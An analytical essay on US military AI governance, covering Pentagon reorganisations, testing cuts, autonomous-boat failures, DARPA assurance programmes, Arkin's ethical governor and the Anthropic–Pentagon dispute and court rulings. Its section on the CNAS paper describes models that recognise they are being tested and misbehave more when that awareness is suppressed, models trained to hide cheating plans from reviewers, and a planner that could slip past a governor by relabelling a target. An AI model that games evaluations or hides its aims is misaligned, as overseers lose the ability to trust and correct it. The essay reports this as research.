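When the Pentagon created the CDAO in 2022, it placed the office directly under the deputy secretary of defense. It also replaced an AI steering group of three-star officers with a council at four-star level. In FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*, Greg Allen, a former official in the Pentagon's AI centre, called the change the "clearest sign yet" that leaders wanted to adopt AI both faster and responsibly. He also asked which issues the new council would decide and on which it would only advise.

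In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, making it report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the Pentagon's AI efforts. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network that the opposite had happened and that the office could now concentrate on delivering AI. Both were talking about AI in general, so even if Mapes is right that delivery has become faster, the people who check the products could have either gained or lost influence.

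They have probably lost some. An official who thinks a product needs more testing must now persuade one more superior before the matter reaches the deputy secretary. The research chief is responsible for speeding up new technology, and under the directive on autonomous weapons he also sets minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Navy gives these jobs to different people in its submarine programme. But a single superior can settle arguments quickly, and he could insist on a test as easily as drop one.

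The Responsible AI Division also has a mixed task. CDAO officials told GAO that its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. Hegseth's January strategy then broadened "Responsible AI" to include using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Unlike the tenets, which describe checks the Pentagon should carry out, this addition describes limits it should refuse, so complying with it does not show whether anyone will monitor the system.

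The office apparently changed its name in autumn 2026. A notice in Soldier Systems (2026) describes a Department of War Super Intelligence Office, which supports the Maven Smart System and aims for an "SI-First" military. According to the notice, existing programmes and partnerships will continue without interruption, and the office's purpose is to put tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". The mention of speed in this statement of purpose is slightly better evidence of the office's priorities than its name, which is weak evidence.

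### Fewer independent testers

The cuts to the operational test office are clearer evidence than the vacancies at the CDAO. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. According to his memo, an internal review had found that the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

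The office therefore lost 51 percent of its staff, while the Pentagon aimed to cut its civilian workforce as a whole by 5 to 8 percent that year. A general shortage of money can't explain such a large difference. Hegseth evidently thought that independent testing was worth less than most of what the Pentagon does, or that other testers could do the office's work.

The second belief has some basis, because the services have their own organisations for operational testing, which run most of the trials. The central office approves test plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports on them to Congress. If it only repeated the services' work, shrinking it would save time without making any weapon more dangerous. But its value comes largely from its independence, since its staff do not work for the service that wants to buy the weapon.

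The cuts apply to tests of every kind of weapon, so they don't show that Hegseth cares less about AI safety in particular. They may matter more for AI than for older technology, because frequently updated software needs repeated trials. A separate audit in December 2025 found that the Pentagon's policies on weapons testing did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. The central office now has half the staff, so fewer of its testers are available for that early work.

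### Programmes that start too early

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. Most are not mainly about AI, but the assessment shows what happens when programmes take technical risks to save time. The Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and early production is supposed to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies.

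Many of the programmes did not speed up. Seven of eight programmes still on the route had technologies that remained immature, and some programmes were ending without producing anything troops could use. The average time to deliver a first capability had risen to more than 12 years for the most expensive conventional programmes.

Suppose the army starts a five-year programme for the munition with a guidance system that has only worked in a laboratory. If engineers need four years to make it work in dust and rain, one year is left for everything else, including trials under jamming. The manager has to miss the deadline or shorten the trials. GAO recommended requiring mature technologies at the start or developing immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This would help both sides of the dispute, since a programme that begins with working technology can finish sooner and still have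 time to test.

The assessment also undermines critics' frequent claim that the Pentagon is fast and careless, because a military that needs 12 years to field a weapon is not fast. The Pentagon can still reward speed without achieving it. A late programme may even be more likely to cut its trials, because its manager's superiors have lost patience.

### Boats that stalled and a fire in Oregon

Several failures in 2025 trials of autonomous boats and drones became public. In August, Reuters reported on a Navy test off California in which a BlackSea Technologies boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a boat made by its rival Saronic ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing boat, throwing the captain into the water. He survived. Reuters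 attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error.

The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause is slight evidence against the critics, since officials were willing to delay a programme they wanted quickly. But they may have been as worried about the boats not working as about people getting hurt.

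In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on failures of Anduril products. During a Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen boats running its software stopped obeying commands and sat idle. They had shut down as a fail-safe, but sailors warned that drifting boats could have caused deaths. In August, a test of an Anduril drone that rams other drones started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon. Anduril replied that it tests and fails often, and improves its products as a result.

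Anduril has a reasonable point. Trials are meant to reveal faults, and a programme whose tests never fail is probably testing too gently. The boats also show a problem with the munition that shuts down when it loses its link. Shutting down is safe over empty ground, but a boat that stops in another vessel's path is a hazard. Engineers are more likely to learn this from an exercise with 30 boats than from a study of one.

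Failures in trials would count against a company or a service if the same fault kept returning, if troops received the product before engineers had corrected it, or if a test exposed people to a danger the organisers could have avoided. The captain who fell into the water may have been exposed to such a danger. Newspapers seldom report successful trials, and they did not say how many hours the boats had run without trouble, so the incidents don't show whether autonomous boats fail more often than crewed ones, or more often than they did a year earlier.

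### What DARPA spends on assurance

The Pentagon funds some research intended mainly to make AI easier to trust. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran its Explainable AI programme, which aimed to create systems that could explain their output to people without losing much accuracy. In a 2021 review of the results, David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and several colleagues reported that users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions without them, and that explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong. But explanations also took effort to understand, which could make people perform worse.

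That last result matters for software such as Maven. An analyst with half an hour for each proposed target could use an explanation to notice that the software had relied on the shape of a roof. If the analyst had only three minutes, a plain warning that the software's output was uncertain might be more useful.

Assured Autonomy, another DARPA programme of the same period, dealt with machines that use learned software to control their movements. Since engineers can't test such software in every situation, the programme worked on ways to check it while it runs. One project studied an aircraft that used a neural network and a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Engineers added monitors that checked for signs that the network had become unreliable, and a simpler system that could then slow or stop the aircraft. A loitering munition can't stop in mid-air, but a similar monitor could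 make it break off an attack when its camera records something unlike its training images.

A newer programme, ASIMOV, concerns constraints more than reliability. In late 2024 DARPA chose companies and universities to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme is producing benchmarks and does not build weapons. If the researchers succeed, a programme office could require a drone to reach a certain score before its operators use it near civilians. But a poor benchmark could do harm, because officials might stop thinking about the problem once a system scores well.

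These three programmes are not enough to work out what share of DARPA's AI spending goes to safety. In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend $2 billion on AI over several years, but this was meant to fund robust and explainable systems as well as new capabilities. The Explainable AI programme itself funded new kinds of machine learning. Many ordinary programmes also include some safety work that has no separate budget line.

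DARPA's research on explaining and monitoring models may not reach weapons, because many of the methods need access to a model's internal workings or training data. DARPA can demand that access from the researchers it pays, but a programme office that buys a finished commercial model gets it only if the contract provides for it. In mid-2025, four years after DARPA's Explainable AI programme ended, the Air Force official in GAO's survey was still complaining that suppliers' models were opaque.

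## Whether constraints on a model's behaviour survive military use

The opaque commercial models that troubled the Air Force official also come with limits on their behaviour. Their makers train some limits into the model and write others into the contract. Armed forces can accept these limits, remove them or substitute their own. The most ambitious proposed limit is friendliness, which means that a highly capable AI would have goals that are good for people in general.

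### Friendliness and the purpose of a weapon

Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a chapter on global risks that a very capable AI could destroy people without hating them. If its goals left people out, it could use up what they need to live while pursuing something else. He therefore wants designers to get the goals right before they build a system too powerful to correct.

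Yudkowsky distinguishes philosophical failure, in which the builders choose a goal that would be bad even if the AI carried it out perfectly, from technical failure, in which the AI doesn't do what its builders think it does. His example of technical failure is a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on pictures the researchers had held back from training, but it failed in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be a legend, but the mistake it describes is real.

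A weapons programme might avoid every technical failure and still fail philosophically, because its purpose is to help one group of people defeat another. Its owner would reject a planning system that gave enemy lives the same weight as lives on its own side. If friendliness requires concern for everyone, the programme's purpose rules it out from the start.

One reply is that goals which are good for people in general don't rule out force. A planner with such goals might defend a town against an army that meant to kill its inhabitants, but it would have to refuse if its owner were the attacker. Few governments would buy a system that might conclude that the other side was right. The argument from purpose is therefore hard to answer for a system that helps decide whether and why to fight. It matters much less for software that steers a drone through jamming, where the practical question is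 whether anyone can build in narrower limits, such as obedience to the law of war.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" with money from the US Army Research Office. He described it in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007) and named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block an attack but not start one.

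The governor stores the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition might forbid attacks on cemeteries, and an obligation might require attacks on enemy tanks in a zone that a commander has named. The governor permits lethal force only if

no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation does.

If the rules don't mention a target, the weapon doesn't fire. If they allow an attack, the governor compares weapons and aiming points to find the option that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even that option would do too much harm given the target's importance. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. An operator can override a refusal, but then bears responsibility for the attack.

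Arkin thinks that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway, whereas a robot has no life to protect and can wait to see who comes out. The argument is reasonable as long as the owner is willing to lose the robot.

The governor can't check whether the facts it receives are true. If the munition's recogniser labels a tractor as a tank, the governor will correctly apply its rules to a false report and permit the strike. The hardest judgements in the law of war often depend on getting such facts right. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd or a fighter who is trying to surrender, and the governor's rules can't determine which he is. People must also tell the governor how important each target is, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against the military value of a target such as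 a bridge.

A governor also does not make a system friendly, because it leaves the goals of the software it constrains unchanged. That is a minor problem for a munition that proposes one strike at a time. But a capable planner whose goals favoured the strike might get around the governor, for example by changing the target's label.

The Army's funding of Arkin's governor is some evidence that the US military cared about constraints long before the present dispute, and so is DARPA's later ASIMOV programme. But no armed force appears to have announced fielding a weapon with the governor, so its record consists of simulations.

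### General-AI projects before the boom

If military money made researchers neglect safety, projects with military connections should have done less safety work than others. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute collected some evidence on this in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He searched publications, conference proceedings and websites for every active project trying to build AGI, and found 45. Few had visible military connections, and most did no visible work on AGI safety.

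Projects with military connections were less likely to work on safety, though probably not because of anything the armed forces did. Most of these projects were American university groups with military grants, and many of them stated purely intellectual goals and did no safety work. But many university groups without military money did no safety work either. The projects that worked on safety were mostly in companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity. Academic researchers may have thought AGI was too distant to be dangerous, whoever paid for their work.

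Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects. Military connections were still uncommon, and most projects still did no visible safety work. Both surveys relied on public information, so they would have missed secret projects and any safety work that a group did not advertise.

The 2017 survey's results are out of date. It listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the largest projects, and both were in the group of companies that worked on safety. By July 2025, OpenAI and Google, DeepMind's parent company, had agreements with the Pentagon. A survey of today's leading developers would find that military connections are normal and that some of the companies with them also do a lot of safety research, but it would not show whether that research makes their models suitable for war.

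### Harmlessness and military work

In *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Withers, Kim and Chiu doubt that constraints on a model's behaviour survive military use. They point out that developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that military work regularly calls for behaviour that conflicts with each of these. An intelligence assistant must withhold a secret from a user without clearance, a planning tool may have to design a decoy operation to mislead an enemy, and a targeting tool has to help people use force.

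A developer can't fix this simply by removing the training. A commander needs a model that will help deceive the enemy but never its own headquarters, so a model that will deceive anyone is of no use. The model must recognise who has authority and what they may order. CNAS compares this with how armed forces expect people to keep secrets and break ordinary rules only with permission. Some defence researchers treat a military model's refusals as defects, and some clearly are, such as refusing to summarise a report on battlefield wounds because the report is violent.

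A wrong objective is worse than a lack of ability because improving the system may increase the harm. Suppose the munition should attack tanks but has learned to attack anything with tracks, and a valley contains 20 tanks and 20 tracked tractors. If it detects half of all tracked vehicles, it will find 10 tanks and 10 tractors. If engineers raise its detection rate to 90 percent, it will find 18 of each. An evaluator who tested it on a range with no tractors would see only that it found more tanks.

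*Off Target* describes a real experiment with the same structure. Researchers trained a software agent to run through obstacle courses and collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. War makes such mistakes more likely to surface, because an enemy tries to create conditions that the trainers didn't foresee.

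Testing is also harder because some recent models can recognise when they are being tested. In some evaluations of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and later models may differ. Still, the result gives militaries reason to distrust a good score in an obviously artificial trial.

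Buyers can also make matters worse. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning showed such a plan, developers could get their models accepted by training them to hide these plans.

CNAS predicts that problems with alignment will eventually limit how much armed forces can use AI. Until recently, models were too weak to run a cyber operation or plan a campaign, so it mattered little whether anyone trusted them to. Armed forces also limit what a model can read and do. As models improve, armed forces give up more by keeping those limits, because a good planner is more useful with access to command systems. An officer who can't tell whether the model is pursuing the right objective must then decide whether to lift the limits despite the risk.

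This is a better version of the argument that safe weapons are more effective, because it explains why a military that wants capability would pay for alignment. But it assumes that the officer will wait for evidence. The Patriot's crews trusted their system without evidence, and in his January memo Hegseth played down the risks of "imperfect alignment". *Off Target* notes that the CDAO's own lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. This makes it more likely that Hegseth meant the term in something like the AI researcher's sense.

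### The clause and the two exclusions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about whether a company could keep its own limits on a model after selling it to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

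That policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not stop the model from answering. The model did retain whatever Anthropic had trained into it. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the policy was in force.

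In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memo then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

### Anthropic's case

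Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January, he said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. This objection might no longer apply if later models proved more reliable.

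In objecting to surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy phone location records, a few analysts could use them to follow only a few people, but a model might piece together the movements of millions. "Any lawful use" would permit this unless a court or Congress objected.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic also says the Pentagon had previously agreed to the same conditions.

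In addition to its engineering arguments, Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and the purpose for which its founders had created it. The Pentagon was worried partly because a supplier with such values might later object to other uses.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide what limits apply to military AI. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If each supplier added its own limits, commanders might face rules that no legislature had passed and that varied between products.

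On this view, the law already set the limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he added that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement".

The Pentagon also objected on operational grounds. In a memo on 2 March, Michael warned that the department could come to depend on a "black box" whose maker might disable or alter it during combat. He complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that its leaders had suggested in December that the military could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the contract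 allowed.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he thinks a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty that a military can't accept in a critical system.

### What the law leaves open

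Parnell's statement suggests that the two sides wanted much the same result and disagreed about who should guarantee it. That disagreement mattered because the law does not forbid autonomous weapons. A munition that searched a valley for tanks could be lawful and still fall under Anthropic's exclusion. Without the exclusion, the main limit would be Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth could rewrite.

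The Pentagon could answer that a weak law should be changed. Senator Schiff's bill would do that, and limits set by Congress would satisfy the Pentagon's principle better than a supplier's policy does. But the Pentagon wanted the clause immediately, before Congress had passed any.

The complaint about an approval role is weaker than it sounds, because the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The telephone call was a way to get an exception to that policy. Still, an officer in battle would hardly have time to call a company for one. With a fixed prohibition, he would at least have known in advance what he could not do.

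### The designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

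Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the formal determinations on 3 March under two different laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

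The military kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran while removing it on the grounds that it was a risk. This may only mean that software takes time to replace in wartime. But it does show that the Pentagon valued what the model could do, and was prepared to lose it eventually rather than accept limits on uses the Pentagon said it did not want.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the determinations in courts in California and Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

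On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was relying instead on a loss of trust in the company.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The court applied a law with a broader definition of risk, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

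| Point | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Errors of procedure | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Effect | Blocks this designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain |

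The appeals court's reasoning covers limits that a developer trains into a model as well as those in a contract, so it matters beyond this one company. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns what the company does, not why. Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make operations fail (Military Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

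The evidence for that prospect was weak. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court relied partly on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. A refusal that is only a nuisance in a laboratory could get people killed in a headquarters under missile attack. Testing before delivery would be the obvious way to look for such refusals, and the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model before approving it.

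Every developer trains its models, and most train them to refuse something. On the majority's reading of the law, the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against any of them, though it might never want to. The court deferred heavily to Hegseth on national security and decided only that his judgement was reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

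On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because the court had reversed similar panels in three major cases since 2018.

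### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said in *Our Agreement with the Department of War* that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes while keeping its own prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It also said it would run the model only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared staff involved.

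The contract language that OpenAI published was weaker than those prohibitions suggest. It ruled out independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the customer. Because OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, it can watch how the model behaves, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov. A small drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in the cloud.

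The other companies on the Pentagon's most classified networks have presumably accepted the clause too, or will have to. Some may have negotiated further terms in private. But a company that now wants a firm limit knows what happened to Anthropic, and has competitors ready to take its place. The Pentagon can create arms-race pressure among its suppliers by buying from the least restrictive one.

### Company rules and military assurance

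The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that company rules were never an adequate safeguard. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the institute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They mean that companies have replaced the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vaguer ones of their own. The paper calls for foundation models to meet the same kind of assurance standards as other defence systems, with acceptable levels of risk set through public deliberation.

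In established practice, engineers start from a particular use, list the hazards and show that each is rare enough. Under the example scale in *MIL-STD-882E*, an "improbable" mishap has less than a one in a million chance of happening in an item's lifetime. Engineers could not show this for a munition by trials alone, because they would need about three million lifetimes without a mishap, so they reason from the known behaviour of parts such as fuzes and switches. A large neural network has no parts that they can analyse in this way, and a general-purpose model has no single use to start from. If a company reports that its model refused 99 percent of harmful requests, engineers can infer little from that figure about how often the model will mistake a school for a barracks.

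Claude's role in Maven supports this objection. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare did not stop Claude from helping to choose targets in Iran, because people made the final decisions. Neither restriction required anyone to measure how many of those targets were wrong. Anthropic's warning about Claude's reliability also seems to apply to some of this work.

AI Now's remedy depends on the Pentagon applying its established methods to such software, which it has not been eager to do. Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems, and the operational test office has lost half its staff. Company limits are a poor substitute for assurance, but a commander has neither if the Pentagon removes the limits without providing assurance. CNAS, which takes the companies' alignment research far more seriously than AI Now does, also wants the government to evaluate models without relying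 on their makers' claims. It recommends exercises in which testers play the part of a model working against its operators, to find out whether anyone would notice.

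## Priorities in British, Chinese, Israeli and Ukrainian programmes

Much is known about the Pentagon's AI because American auditors, judges and members of Congress publish so much. Other armed forces reveal far less, but the same signs can still suggest what they put first: where they direct additional money and staff, what their programme managers measure, whether failing a safety criterion can stop a programme, and whether managers give up capability or safety when they can't achieve both. The evidence varies too much between countries for a ranking to mean much.

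| Country | Best public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Official rules and a yearly self-assessment | No figures on systems, refusals or accidents |
| China | Thousands of procurement notices | No secret purchases and no test results |
| Israel | Anonymous testimony from intelligence officers | The military disputes it and has published no records |
| Ukraine | Estimates from the front | Many drones reach a target or miss it, but nobody counts the wrong targets |

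### Britain's directive

Britain has the most detailed public rules of the four. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to AI that the ministry builds or buys to meet a defence need. It covers software that helps commanders choose a course of action, so a British equivalent of Maven would have to comply with it, whereas the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover Maven.

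In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice.

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Show safe behaviour under conditions outside those the system was designed for | Give evidence that the tests covered enough cases |
| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and verification | Collect the verification data separately where possible |
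| Use | Monitor performance | Have an expert check output that supports important or risky decisions |
| Oversight | Appoint a senior officer for responsible AI in each main organisation | Give large or risky projects an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance |

Targeting software probably needs the expert check more than any other safeguard, but the check is only recommended. A large project could also meet every compulsory requirement in the table without an independent ethics check.

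The developers of the hypothetical loitering munition would have to show what it does under jamming and consider whether it should "fail safe" by shutting down or "fail operational" by flying on. JSP 936 doesn't prescribe either option, so the munition that flies on could pass if the responsible official accepted its 3 unintended hits for every 15 intended ones.

That official's rank depends on the risk rating given to each use of AI, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. "Critical" risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. "Major" risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee, and each service or agency handles its own moderate and minor ones. The rating measures the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A manager who is too optimistic about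 the munition's abort switch could therefore rate the risk too low for the decision to reach a minister.

Unlike the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, JSP 936 also requires officials to halt development or use if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, until they can manage the risk. They must not adopt AI where they can't assure it well enough. But in a cover note, the ministry calls the requirements an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. A team that can't comply may adapt the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk. Teams may also trade off ethical risks against operational effectiveness if a senior officer makes sure that someone identifies and manages the consequences.

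### Britain's first year under the rules

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises what these senior officers reported after about a year. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had each named a senior officer, and more than half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. A few said they weren't yet using AI.

All the officers stressed access to skilled people in their statements, and the Ministry of Defence calls the shortage its most significant challenge. In some organisations, technical experts support the senior officer on top of their ordinary jobs. The organisations also lacked consistent contract terms for suppliers and were still turning the policy into instructions for particular uses. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for people who build and buy AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The handbook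 may help the organisations write these instructions. The ministry's toolkit for rating ethical risks is not open to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards.

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the point that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical checks. The 2025 report doesn't say how much the ministry then spent on this work, a figure that would show how it prioritised its spending.

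The senior officers have less power than their title suggests. They set up procedures and make sure problems reach the right people, but they don't test systems, certify them or take responsibility for putting them into service. The technical authority in the US Navy's submarine programme has far more power.

The ministry calls its implementation "formative", which seems fair. Its claim that oversight has kept pace with the use of AI is harder to accept, because the ministry is judging itself and doesn't say how many systems it has, how many it has rejected or how many have failed. When GAO questioned American officials, four of the ten admitted that their requirements didn't match the tenets. British officials might give similar answers if an outside auditor asked them. Britain has stricter written rules than the Pentagon on decision-support software, but nobody has shown publicly that it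 follows them more closely.

### What the Chinese military buys

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its contracts and requests for bids. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is a tiny part of Chinese military spending, and the notices leave out secret purchases.

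The study examined in detail the 338 organisations that had won at least two of the contracts. State-owned companies won the most money, $242.9 million, and their average contract was worth about $747,000. The leading one was China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, drones and command systems and won 90 contracts. Companies that didn't describe themselves as state-owned won 764 contracts, more than any other group, but their average contract was worth about $170,000. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, has sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, although state-owned companies had traditionally supplied complete weapons.

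Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed a large part of a set of more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to find submarines from sonar data, combine images from satellites and drones, recognise targets and suggest decisions to commanders. It also wanted systems to produce deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings of real people). None of the requests was for a major weapon.

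Many of the requests set a deadline of only three to six months, which leaves little time for trials in bad weather or under jamming and suggests that speed comes first. But the small budgets suggest that many of the products are prototypes, and the PLA could test the successful ones properly before giving them to troops. If so, the short deadlines are much less worrying than they would be for finished weapons.

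### Testing among the purchases

Some of the money goes to checking AI. McFaul and colleagues describe a contract with Beijing Jiao Tong University for software that analyses uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The contract also covered an environment for verifying the results. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates deceptive virtual targets for drones, which could help engineers find out what fools a target recogniser. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000, more than four times the average for a research institution, to design and verify an algorithm.

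The PLA also writes reliability into some requirements. Probasco and colleagues describe a request for security cameras that would capture the wrong subject less than once in 10 million times and identify a person whose face was turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 percent accuracy. But mistakes by these cameras would mostly inconvenience the PLA's own staff and visitors at a gate, so the requirement is weak evidence of how accurate a targeting system would have to be.

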